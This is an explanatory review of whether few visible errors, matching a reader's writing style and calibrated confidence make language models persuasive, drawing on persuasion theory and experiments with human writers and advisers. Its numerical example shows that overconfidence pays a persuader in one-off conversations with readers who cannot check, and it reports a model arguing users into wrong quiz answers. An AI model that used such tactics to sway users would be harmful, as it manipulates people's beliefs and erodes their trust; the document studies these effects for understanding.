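# How error avoidance, style matching and calibrated confidence affect the persuasiveness of language models

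## The three features of text and how persuasion is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Most models the public uses have also gone through preference training, in which a developer adjusts the model towards answers preferred by human raters or by a second model standing in for them.

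*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, found that language models most often persuade about as well as people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models were more persuasive than expert debaters in live text conversations. Why they persuade so well is less settled, but three features of the text may be part of the reason: few mistakes that a reader would notice, a style close to the reader's own, and confidence that matches how often the writer is right. A rival explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation.

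An invented exchange illustrates the three features. A woman types to a chatbot, all in lower case, that her town wants to charge for parking on main street and it feels like a cash grab. A decent reply would be, "Probably because the spaces are full all day. A small charge gets people to move on sooner, so the next driver finds a spot." If "move on sooner" were changed to "stay much longer", the reason would contradict the conclusion, and most readers would notice. A reply could also make the same argument without errors but in a style far from hers: "The principal rationale for kerbside tariffs is the maximisation of vehicular turnover." Or it could match her style but be overconfident, adding that the shops on her street will "absolutely" sell more within a month, which nobody can know.

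### Visible and hidden errors

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) lists ten kinds of problem that ordinary readers can spot. The researchers paid crowd workers to mark and explain every problem in about 1,300 news-style paragraphs, some written by people and some by models up to GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Those models are long out of date, but the categories are still useful. For questions of persuasion, they can be grouped into errors of language (missing, misplaced or misspelled words), errors of coherence (text that contradicts itself, wanders off the subject or makes no sense) and errors of fact (a wrong sum or a false statement about the world). The paper classes coherence errors as language errors, but this report separates them because a contradiction, unlike a typo, undermines the argument.

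A visible error is a mistake of any of these kinds that the reader notices; a hidden error is one that nobody notices. Visibility therefore depends on the reader as well as on the text. Dou and colleagues define one category of factual error as a statement that the annotator knows to be wrong, and their example puts Justin Trudeau in office as prime minister of Japan. Another category, "Needs Google", covers claims that a reader cannot check without a search, such as where an obscure artist lives. If that claim is false, the error stays hidden from almost everyone. (Human-written news drew more "Needs Google" marks than any model's text did.)

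A text without visible errors may still be full of false statements. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". Those ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Some researchers combine the more basic failures into a single score, task completion, which measures whether a message is legible, stays on topic and argues for its assigned side. A message can meet all three criteria and still contain several typos and a false statistic.

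### Style matching and accommodation

Style matching is the similarity between two people's ways of writing, apart from what they say. The standard measure looks only at function words: articles, prepositions, pronouns and other small words that carry little meaning alone. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, use eight categories: adverbs, articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, impersonal pronouns, negations, personal pronouns and prepositions. An older version, which Language Log's *Little words* sets out, has nine; the ninth is quantifiers. For each category, p1 and p2 are the percentages of each person's words that belong to it, and the score is

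1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2 + 0.0001)

If articles make up 8% of one person's words and 6% of the other's, the difference is 2, the sum is 14, and the score for articles is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. *Understanding and Using LSM*, published by LIWC, the word-counting software behind most of this research, explains that the 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither person uses a word from the category. The final score is the unweighted average over the categories.

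The formula depends on the relative gap between the two parties' rates. With articles at 3% and 1%, the difference is again two points, but the score falls to 0.50, so a rare category such as negations can lower the average as much as a common one. Scores are also unstable for short messages. If one party's article rate is 10%, a twenty-word reply with two articles matches it and scores 1 for that category, while a reply with one article scores 0.67. For this reason, Durandard and colleagues mostly pool everything each party wrote in a conversation and treat turn-by-turn scores with more caution. They cite LIWC's guidance that most conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94, and ordinary texts that are not conversations between 0.75 and 0.88.

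Two people who wrote alike before they met will score high even if neither adapts to the other. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* criticises earlier research for assuming that the similarity arose during the conversation. Accommodation means that one party shifts its language towards or away from the other's. To show it, a researcher has to observe the language changing, or compare a writer set up to adapt with one that does not. The score also leaves out slang, capital letters and tone, so a chatbot could copy the woman's informal lower-case style and still match her poorly on prepositions.

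### Expressed confidence and calibration

Expressed confidence is how sure a text sounds, whether through a stated probability ("80% likely") or through its wording. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, count three kinds of words. Hedges weaken a claim (maybe, probably), boosters strengthen it (deeply, heartily) and maximizers express the highest degree (completely, totally).

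Calibration is the match between a speaker's expressed confidence and the share of their statements that turn out to be true. If a speaker makes ten statements at 80% confidence and eight are true, the speaker is well calibrated at that level. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, so a speaker with only five true statements would be overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten statements are too few to judge by, since even a perfectly calibrated speaker would get exactly eight right only about three times in ten. Researchers collect many more and plot accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated speaker's points lie along the diagonal.

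Calibration is different from both sounding sure and being right. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" about everything and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but probably doesn't inspire much confidence. When ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state a probability with each answer in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

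Calibration is a property of averages, and this weakness matters for persuasion. The speaker with eight true statements out of ten expressed 80% confidence in all ten, so the listener couldn't use tone to pick out the two false ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term discrimination for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation, it puts models' confidence signals at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At 0.71, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct ones.

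The reader's confidence is another separate quantity. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers after reading the models' explanations. People's confidence matched the answers' actual accuracy much less closely than the models' did, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much.

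### Measures of persuasion

In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a text or chat with a persuader, and then rate their agreement again. A control group gives the same ratings without the persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the persuasion group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points.

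Suppose both groups start at 47, and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 49. The persuasive effect is 9 points, not 11, because people's answers drift a little when someone asks them the same question twice, and the persuaded group would have moved 2 points anyway. The "before" answers are still useful because they let the researcher correct for any difference in where the groups began. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had the control group chat with a model about a neutral topic, so that the experience of chatting could not account for the difference.

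Two effects in percentage points are not always comparable. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment on propaganda in which 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a thesis, against 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3. The 19.1-point gap is a difference in the share of people who agree, not an average shift on a 0–100 scale. An average shift also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, since nine points can mean that everyone shifted by nine or that one person in ten shifted by ninety. Most experiments measure the effect within minutes. When researchers in the 2025 study re-contacted people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

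Other experiments measure what people do. Liu and colleagues gave people a quiz with two possible answers per question while a persuader, human or model, argued for one of them. They measured compliance, the percentage of questions on which the quiz taker chose the suggested answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader who argued for wrong answers and had no influence would still record compliance of around 30%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, compliance was 45.7%, but the 15.1-point drop in correct answers from the solo group is a better measure of its influence.

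Donations are harder to fake. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation, so an increase of one percentage point in the share donated means an extra penny per person on average.

Many studies of errors and tone instead measure perceived credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the source seems, or reliance, which is whether people follow a model's answer or advice in their own decisions. Neither is the same as persuasion. Noels and colleagues class credibility ratings as a proxy, and one experiment they describe shows why. Telling readers that a machine had written some advice lowered their opinion of the author's competence but did not change their willingness to follow the advice. Reliance is closer to persuasion, and compliance in a quiz is almost a case of it. Still, a person may copy an answer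 to save effort without changing their view, and much of the advice that people rely on comes from a model that was not trying to convince them of anything.

### Randomised features and measured features

To find out whether a feature of a message affects its persuasiveness, a researcher can write versions that differ only in that feature, such as one with typos and one without, and randomly assign each reader to one of them. Apart from the version they read, the two groups differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in their opinions can be attributed to the typos.

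However, the versions may differ in more than the typos. The formal reply about kerbside tariffs is less like the woman's own writing, but it is also harder to read and may sound more expert. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "confounding features" for anything else in the text that affects the outcome, such as length. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) tried to alter single features by intervening inside the model as it wrote, and concluded that even such edits are rarely "surgical". Randomising a feature gives good evidence about the combined effect of all the changes, but it shows the feature's own effect only to the extent that the researcher held everything else constant.

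Researchers often do not randomise the feature they are studying. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions that models received, so differences in persuasion between instructions are causal effects. The instruction to argue with facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation and found that instructions which produced more claims persuaded more. This finding is a correlation, since an instruction to use facts may change the structure and tone of a reply as well as the number of claims.

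Mediation analysis tries to get from the correlation to a cause. It estimates how much of an effect runs through a measured feature by multiplying how much the treatment changes the feature by how strongly the feature is associated with the outcome. Liu and colleagues used it to investigate why Claude won more compliance than human persuaders. Claude used more maximizers (words like "completely"), chats with more maximizers had higher compliance, and the product was about 1.5 points of the roughly 8-point difference in compliance. They note that maximizers may stand in for features they did not measure, and that they counted words without regard to context, so "completely" would count as a maximizer even in "I'm not completely sure".

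*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) uses a calculus course to illustrate a deeper problem. Students are randomly assigned to have weekly quizzes or not, and those with quizzes do better in the exam. To test whether they did better because they studied more, the standard method compares students who studied for equally long and checks whether the quizzes still make a difference. But a student who studied for 28 hours without quizzes to push her probably likes mathematics more than one who studied for 28 hours with them, and liking mathematics raises grades in other ways too. The students being compared are therefore likely to differ in more than the quizzes, even though the quizzes were assigned at random. In Simonsohn's simulation, the method attributed an entire effect to a mediator that played no part in it.

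A persuader may also use maximizers such as "completely" more often in easy cases, where people comply whatever the wording. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, recommend adding features to the treatment or removing them, and seeing how the effect changes. For Claude, that would mean rerunning the quiz with the maximizers removed from half of its messages.

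## What theories of persuasion predict about errors, similarity and confidence

Psychologists built most theories of persuasion decades before language models existed, to explain speeches, advertisements and conversations between people. Few of them mention typos or how often a writer uses prepositions, so applying them to error avoidance, style matching and calibrated confidence takes some inference.

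### Careful readers and hurried ones

By the 1970s, persuasion researchers had found that nearly every variable they studied, even the speaker's expertise, raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explained these mixed results by how much the audience thinks. They call careful thinking "elaboration". A reader who elaborates compares each argument with what she already knows and judges whether it supports the conclusion. Persuasion through elaboration takes the "central route". On the "peripheral route", the reader barely weighs the arguments and relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most reading falls somewhere between the two. How much a reader elaborates depends on her motivation (whether the subject affects her) and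 her ability (whether she has the time and knowledge, and can follow the text).

Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students in a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer, while the other hasn't and relies on rules of thumb, such as that "a" is seldom correct. His choices draw on what he knows about exams, not on the subject. The woman from the parking example is in his position if she knows nothing about how charges affect drivers. She can't test the argument, but she can judge whether the writer seems competent. Cues should therefore matter most when readers are unwilling or unable to check the arguments, because these readers still want to be right and the cue is the best evidence they have. A reader who does study the arguments has better evidence, so the cue counts for less.

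The psychologist Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Its heuristics are rules people have learned from experience, such as "experts know best" or "my own group can be trusted". *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) is more specific than Petty and Cacioppo's work about when a reader stops thinking. She stops when her confidence in her judgement reaches the level she wants, called the "sufficiency threshold". She tries the rules first because they take little effort, and thinks hard only if they leave her below the threshold. Say the woman wants to be 70% sure about parking charges. If a smooth, assured reply makes her 75% sure, she stops there. If she has to vote on the charges and wants to be 90% sure, she goes back to the argument. On this account, a visible error lowers her confidence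 and makes her check the argument again, while an assured tone can raise her confidence enough that she stops checking early.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) tested the idea on students who read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal such as switching to three terms a year. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, and the others expected to discuss a different topic. Students who expected to discuss the proposal were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. The other students were persuaded more when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments he gave.

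This is the textbook pattern, but the evidence for it was weaker than it sounds. The theory predicts a difference between the two groups, but when Chaiken tested for that difference directly, it was not significant for either arguments (p = 0.24) or likability (p = 0.25). A second experiment, with 80 students, gave stronger evidence. It compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. Students whom the proposal would not affect moved 4.68 points on a 15-point scale for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Students whom it would affect moved more for the unlikable speaker (3.73 against 2.78), though that smaller gap could have been chance.

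### Why opinions formed from cues should fade

Petty and Cacioppo also predict that opinions formed on the peripheral route fade faster, predict behaviour less well and give way more easily to counter-arguments. A reader who elaborates relates each new argument to what she already knows about the subject, and doing this repeatedly strengthens the links between her conclusion and the reasons for it. A reader who agrees because the writer seems competent uses that impression only once. When she forgets the writer, she has no reasons from which to rebuild her opinion or answer someone who argues the other side.

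About ten days after the first experiment, Chaiken had the students telephoned under the pretext of a campus survey. Among those who had read the likable administrator's arguments, opinion change fell from 2.59 to 1.65 points in the uninvolved group but did not fall in the involved group (2.48, then 2.78). The theory fits less well with the drop from 3.28 to 2.15 among involved students who had read six arguments from the unlikable administrator, since they presumably had plenty of reasons to remember.

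Repetition can also sustain a cue-based opinion, which Petty and Cacioppo give as a reason for repeating advertisements and political posters. A single conversation lacks this repetition, so if part of its effect lasts a month, as GPT-4o's did, the effect probably did not depend on cues alone.

### When polish backfires

The two-route theories imply that different kinds of error should make a text less persuasive to different readers. A typo is a cue, so it should matter most to readers who aren't weighing the argument, provided they read closely enough to notice it. A contradiction should matter most to careful readers. A familiar style and a confident tone should help mainly with hurried readers.

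The direction of an effect can also change. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes the roles that Petty gives one variable at different levels of thought. When the audience thinks little, a speaker's attractiveness is a cue. When it thinks a lot, her looks can become an argument, for instance if she is selling a beauty product. In between, people are unsure whether the message deserves their attention, and an attractive speaker can persuade them to give it. Puckett and colleagues (1983) found that an attractive source raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak. By the same logic, a polished and friendly reply could make weak arguments less persuasive by getting people to read them carefully.

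Cues can also influence careful readers. In a 1994 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, people read about a fictional answering machine. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or mixed. People who thought their opinion unimportant relied on the source alone. People who thought it important followed the arguments when these clearly contradicted the source, but when the arguments were mixed, the source influenced what even these readers thought about the machine. Arguments about real policies are often mixed, so a confident or polished text could sway people who believe they are judging it on its merits.

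### Credibility and ease of reading

Carl Hovland's group at Yale made persuasion a major subject of experiments in the 1950s, before either model existed. Much of its work concerned source credibility, since people accept a claim partly because of who makes it. Credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness, and the three features should affect them differently. Spelling mistakes suggest a lack of expertise, while a false statement can also reduce trust if the reader thinks it is a lie. Similarity should mainly raise trust, and confidence should mainly raise apparent expertise.

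The two parts are hard to separate in practice. Chaiken's students found the administrator who had praised undergraduates more likable, and they also rated him more expert and less biased, although his praise had no bearing on his knowledge of term dates. Similarly, a chatbot that users like because it writes as they do might also seem more competent to them.

A source's credibility should matter less to people who are more involved in an issue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cite two earlier experiments that found this. Verplanken (1991), in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, found the same outside the laboratory, with adults of various ages and backgrounds who received a message about the risks of generating electricity from coal. Credible sources persuaded them more only if they were unlikely to think hard about the message. But Chaiken's results suggest that involvement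 weakens the effect of credibility without eliminating it. The correlation between perceived expertise and opinion change was 0.29 among her uninvolved students and 0.25 among the involved ones. A source can also gain credibility by appearing to argue against its own interests, as when a parking company admits that parking charges hurt some shops.

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. According to a theory that Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz helped to develop, people mistake this ease for a sign that a claim is true, without having to judge its source. The mistake is understandable because familiar statements are easier to read and often true. The theory predicts that a misspelled word or a tangled sentence will make a claim feel less true because it interrupts reading. A claim should feel truer if its wording is close to the reader's own, or if it is short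 and has no hedges. A false statement in clear prose reads as easily as a true one, so fluency doesn't help readers detect hidden errors.

The effect should disappear if the reader realizes that the text is easy to read for an irrelevant reason, such as large print. Some psychologists have also proposed that difficult text makes people slow down and reason more carefully, though the evidence for this has replicated poorly. If they are right, some difficulty might make a strong argument more persuasive.

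### Adaptation as courtesy or as tactic

The theory that deals most directly with similarity is communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles began developing in the 1970s. Giles and Ogay describe how people constantly adjust the way they communicate to become more or less like each other, and they treat these adjustments as a sign of the social distance between them. Becoming more alike, or convergence, signals a wish for approval, and the other person tends to respond warmly. A chatbot that picks up the woman's short informal sentences should therefore seem friendlier than one that keeps using terms like "kerbside tariffs". The theory is less useful for errors and confidence, though it does suggest that an informal slip may do no harm in an informal chat, and that a reply full of "absolutely" will irritate someone who writes "maybe" a lot.

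Convergence can go too far. A First Look, the companion website to a communication textbook, describes overaccommodation, which may be well meant but makes the recipient feel worse. For example, an adult might speak to an elderly neighbour as if to a child. Group membership can also reverse the effect of convergence, because people sometimes make their speech less like a speaker's to show that they belong to a different group. Someone who dislikes chatbots may find one that adopts her slang more irritating than one that doesn't. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) reviews the theory with digital communication in mind.

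The persuasion knowledge model describes a different kind of reversal, which happens when people recognise a persuasion tactic. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored what audiences know about persuaders. People learn from experience what advertisers and salespeople want and which tricks they use. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, call this a literacy in marketing tactics. A customer who recognises flattery as a tactic, for example, hears a salesman's compliment about her coat as part of the sale. Style matching would likewise lose its appeal once recognised, and boosters would sound like a sales pitch. Visible errors might help a little by making a text look unscripted.

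Chaiken's second experiment contains a hint of this. The speaker who flattered the students' university and city came across as warmer and friendlier than the one who insulted them, but less sincere. (He also gave fewer arguments, which may have contributed.)

Suspicion takes some effort, however. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, an online summary of marketing research, Campbell and Kirmani showed in 2000 that people infer a persuader's motive more readily when the motive comes easily to mind and they have attention to spare. Hurried readers, who depend most on cues, are therefore also the least likely to ask why the cues are there. Suspicion also varies with temperament. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* found that people who focus on avoiding losses were warier of advertisements than people who focus on gains, but the two groups judged the brands alike when the manipulative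 intent was either obvious or well hidden.

### Confidence on credit

The confidence heuristic is the rule that someone who sounds sure probably knows. It is sensible if people usually sound sure for good reason, and it predicts that boosters make speakers more persuasive and hedges make them less so. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners do more than apply this rule. They say confidence influences people because, without other information, people assume it is a valid sign of being right. Other researchers call this the presumption of calibration. It lasts until the listener learns how often the speaker's confidence has been justified. After that, a mistake should damage a confident speaker's credibility more than a hesitant speaker's. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) supports this prediction with two experiments on testimony. Pozzi adds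 that listeners consider the speaker's evidence, so a witness who names the wrong person but had good grounds for doing so should keep more trust than one who guessed.

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers with an invented listener who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. An adviser tells him that she is "90% sure" of something. He thinks she is equally likely to be reliable, in which case she is right 90% of the time when she speaks this way, or an overclaimer, in which case she is right 60% of the time. His belief in her claim is the average of the two:

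0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Then he finds out that the claim was false. A reliable adviser makes such an error 10% of the time and an overclaimer 40% of the time, so the chance that she is reliable falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

He will believe her next confident claim at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%.

Suppose she had hedged the false claim instead. Reliable advisers are wrong in 40% of their hedged statements and overclaimers in 50%, so he learns little from the error about which type she is. The chance that she is reliable falls only to 44%, and his belief in her next confident claim falls only to about 73%.

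If he never learns that the claim was false, he still gives the next one a 75% chance of being true. He may even come to trust her more. If she makes ten confident claims and he counts all ten as correct because he notices no mistakes, his belief in the eleventh rises to 89%, even if she is an overclaimer who is right 60% of the time. A listener who knows that he would catch only one error in ten learns far less from noticing no mistakes, and his belief rises only to 77%. The difference matters for text that contains many claims its readers can't check.

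Suppose, with the same numbers, that she is about to say something false. He will be 75% confident in it if she sounds sure and 55% if she hedges, so sounding sure immediately gains her 20 points. If he is certain to discover the error, he will also believe each of her later confident claims about 7 points less, and after three of them hedging would have been the better choice. If he discovers only one such error in ten, it takes about 27 later claims. A persuader who cares only about influence therefore has a good reason to be calibrated in a long relationship with someone who checks, but very little reason in a single conversation with someone who can't.

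This listener is simpler than any real one. He knows how often each type of adviser is right, and he judges an adviser only by her tone and record.

### The predictions together, and whether they can fail

The table compares the theories. "Helps" and "hurts" refer to persuasion, and many entries are inferences from each theory's mechanism.

| Theory | Visible errors | Style matching | Expressed confidence | What should weaken or reverse the effect |
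|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood model | Typos hurt as cues, contradictions as bad arguments | Helps as a cue | Helps as a cue | Careful reading weakens cues; at middling involvement, an appealing style can expose weak arguments |
| Heuristic-systematic model | Hurt, and prompt closer checking | Helps if it suggests a shared group | Helps, and can end checking early | Clear arguments that contradict the cue |
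| Source credibility | Hurt apparent expertise | Helps, mainly through trust | Helps apparent expertise | High involvement; signs of self-interest |
| Processing fluency | Hurt by interrupting reading | Helps because the wording is familiar | Helps if it makes claims shorter | An irrelevant reason for the ease |
| Communication accommodation theory | Little effect in an informal chat | Helps by signalling approval | Helps if close to the listener's own | Overaccommodation; a wish to keep a distance |
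| Persuasion knowledge model | May help a text look unscripted | Hurts once it looks like a tactic | Hurts once it sounds like a pitch | Suspicion fades if the reader is busy or the motive is hidden |
| Confidence heuristic and presumption of calibration | Hurt most when the false claim sounded sure | No prediction | Helps | Evidence that the speaker's confidence is unjustified |

These theories allow so many exceptions that almost any result might seem to fit. Critics have raised this objection to the elaboration likelihood model in particular. A First Look credits it to Paul Mongeau and James Stiff, who charged that nobody can adequately test or refute the theory, especially as it does not settle what makes an argument strong. For example, a researcher who decides what role typos played only after seeing an experiment's result can explain any outcome. If typos lowered persuasion, they were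 a cue. If they made no difference, the readers were thinking too carefully to mind, and if they raised persuasion, they must have distracted people from a weak argument.

Defenders of the model reply that one variable can play several roles, but only under conditions that a researcher can specify in advance. An experimenter can vary the typos, the strength of the arguments and how much the subject matters to readers. If typos work as a cue, they should reduce persuasion mainly among uninvolved readers, and about equally for strong and weak arguments. If they work by distraction, they should make strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. These predictions differ, and results could contradict either one. The reply seems right, but "moderate" involvement has no agreed value, and a researcher with results that don't fit can still decide that the readers were more involved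 than planned.

Tests of the model have had mixed results. Verplanken's field experiment on coal matched its predictions. But when Schultz, Kitchen and colleagues repeated the model's most-cited study in advertising, they reproduced only three of its 27 findings. They suggest that changes in technology and consumer habits may have made theories from the age of mass media outdated, so the failure need not mean that the original results were wrong.

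Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that there are two routes. They propose that cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. If so, "An expert recommends it" and "the spaces are full all day" would work in the same way, and a confident tone would persuade any reader who thought it relevant, however carefully she read. The invented listener fits this view better than the two-route view. He thinks as carefully as anyone could, but the adviser's tone still persuades him because he has no other evidence.

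## Experiments with human writers, speakers and advisers

Researchers tested predictions like these on people long before language models could write persuasively. They put typos into emails, had a speaker copy a listener's movements, and made financial advisers sound surer than their record justified. The evidence is uneven. Experiments on confidence often measured how much advice influenced people, but experiments on errors mostly asked readers what they thought of the writer, and experiments on similarity seldom involved written arguments.

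### Typos and grammar mistakes

Customers of an unfamiliar online shop have little to judge it by except its website. In *How Presentation Flaws Affect Perceived Site Quality, Trust, and Intention to Purchase*, Everard and Galletta (2005) tested with 272 students whether errors, poor style and missing content make a site seem worse, and whether this reduces trust and, in turn, willingness to buy. In an earlier experiment with 160 students, they had varied the three flaws independently, giving eight combinations. All three affected how good the site seemed, but the effect depended on whether students perceived a flaw, not on whether it was there. This supports the distinction between visible and hidden errors. It also suggests that readers may mark a text down for a mistake it doesn't contain, for example when a correct spelling looks wrong to them.

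Willingness to buy is closer to persuasion than a rating of the writer is. But the researchers randomised only the flaws, so, as is usual in mediation analysis, the links from quality to trust and from trust to willingness to buy may be confounded.

Vignovic and Thompson (2010), in *Computer-Mediated Cross-Cultural Collaboration*, had people judge a possible colleague from a single email. Grammatical errors made the sender seem less conscientious, intelligent and trustworthy, though readers were more forgiving if they knew the sender came from another culture. An excuse doesn't always help, however. Everard and McCoy, in *Effect of Presentation Flaw Attribution on Website Quality, Trust, and Abandonment*, described flaws in an online shop's website caused by either the shop's own developer or its service provider. People who blamed the developer thought worse of the site, but trust fell regardless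 of whom people blamed.

Some of these effects are unsurprising given how they were measured. Queen and Boland (2015), in *I think your going to like me*, inserted typos or grammar mistakes into replies to an advertisement for a housemate. Replies with either kind of mistake got lower ratings on an "academic" scale, but one item on that scale was "This email reads well", which partly measures whether readers noticed the mistakes.

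News readers seem fairly tolerant of grammatical errors. Appelman and Schmierbach (2018), in *Make No Mistake?*, gave people an article with no, 10 or 30 errors. NewsLab, a website for journalists, summarises two of their experiments, one with 159 Americans recruited online and one with 164 students. In both, it took a relatively large number of errors to make the article seem worse, less credible and less informative. The drop in perceived informativeness is the most relevant result here because it concerns the content and not just the writer.

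A thesis on the same subject, *Grammar and cognitive processing of news articles*, found that grammatical errors were associated with more mental effort, poorer memory of the article and lower credibility. The thesis interprets the extra effort as a sign of deep processing, which would mean that errors do more than give hurried readers a cue. But the poorer memory seems to be evidence against deep processing. Readers who have to work out what a sentence means may have less attention left to judge the argument.

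Gramacho's *If you make a mistake, fix it* came closest to measuring persuasion. It tested five versions of a piece of health news in Brazil, attributed either to the news site G1 or to a WhatsApp message. Grammatical errors generally changed neither the credibility of the news nor readers' intention to get vaccinated. The one exception was that readers who thought the news came from G1 found a corrected version more credible than one with serious errors. The vaccination result is hard to interpret, because a single news item may not change anybody's plans even if it is well written.

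These experiments show that readers think less of people who make visible mistakes, but whether the mistakes also weaken an argument is still mostly a guess. The experiments did not test contradictions or false statements. The evidence from humans on factual mistakes comes from experiments on witnesses and advisers, which varied confidence at the same time.

### Matching and mimicry

The best-known research on matching function words is about romance. *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues, 2011) analysed conversations between speed daters and found that closely matched pairs were more likely to want to meet again. It also scored couples' instant messages for matching. Roughly three quarters of the closely matched couples were still together three months later, compared with just over half of the others.

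The researchers did not randomise anything, so attraction may have caused the matching, for instance because people listen more closely to someone they like. The pairs may also have talked alike before they met. Even if matching does cause liking, people can like someone without accepting their argument.

Experiments on mimicry randomly assign which participants are copied. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee had a computer-generated figure in virtual reality argue to students that they should have to carry identity cards on campus. The figure copied some students' head movements after a four-second delay. For the others, it replayed the movements of an earlier participant. Students agreed more with the figure when it copied them, and few noticed the copying. Both groups heard the same argument, which makes this a cleaner test than most experiments on text.

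In *Mimicry for Money*, Van Baaren, Holland and colleagues (2003) found that a waitress earned larger tips when they had her repeat customers' orders word for word than when she did not. But repeating an order also shows that she has heard it correctly, so the customers may simply have been rewarding good service.

Later work casts some doubt on the effects of mimicry. In *Testing the Relationship Between Mimicry, Trust and Rapport in Virtual Reality Conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) first found, with 50 people, that virtual characters created more rapport when they copied a participant's head and upper body movements. In a preregistered second experiment with 40 people, they found no effect on rapport or trust. That sample could easily have missed a small effect, and neither experiment measured persuasion, so the results do not directly contradict Bailenson and Yee.

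None of these researchers varied function words, such as articles and prepositions, and then measured a change of opinion, so using their findings on dates, tips and head movements to predict that style matching will persuade people is an extrapolation.

### Why people prefer confident advisers

The evidence on confidence is better, partly because researchers can change how sure someone sounds without changing much else. In three experiments, Price and Stone (*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, 2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that both advisers always favoured the same outcome, but the overconfident one added 15 points, so that 65% became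 80%. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001) reports that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

Price and Stone attribute this to the confidence heuristic. The students thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought he had been right more often, although both advisers had the same record.

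At least part of the preference may have a simpler explanation, which is that the overconfident adviser's forecasts come closer on average. Suppose each stock has a 65% chance of rising. When one rises, an adviser who said 80% is off by 20 points and one who said 65% is off by 35. When one falls, they are off by 80 and 65. The overconfident adviser therefore misses by 41 points on average and the calibrated one by 45.5, so a student who judged them by how close their forecasts came would pick the wrong adviser. Researchers usually square each miss before averaging, because large misses then count for more and honest probabilities get the best score. The calibrated adviser scores better on that measure, but few people would work it out in their heads. Sah and colleagues make the related point that the overconfident adviser can seem the more accurate of the two more often when stocks are considered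 one at a time.

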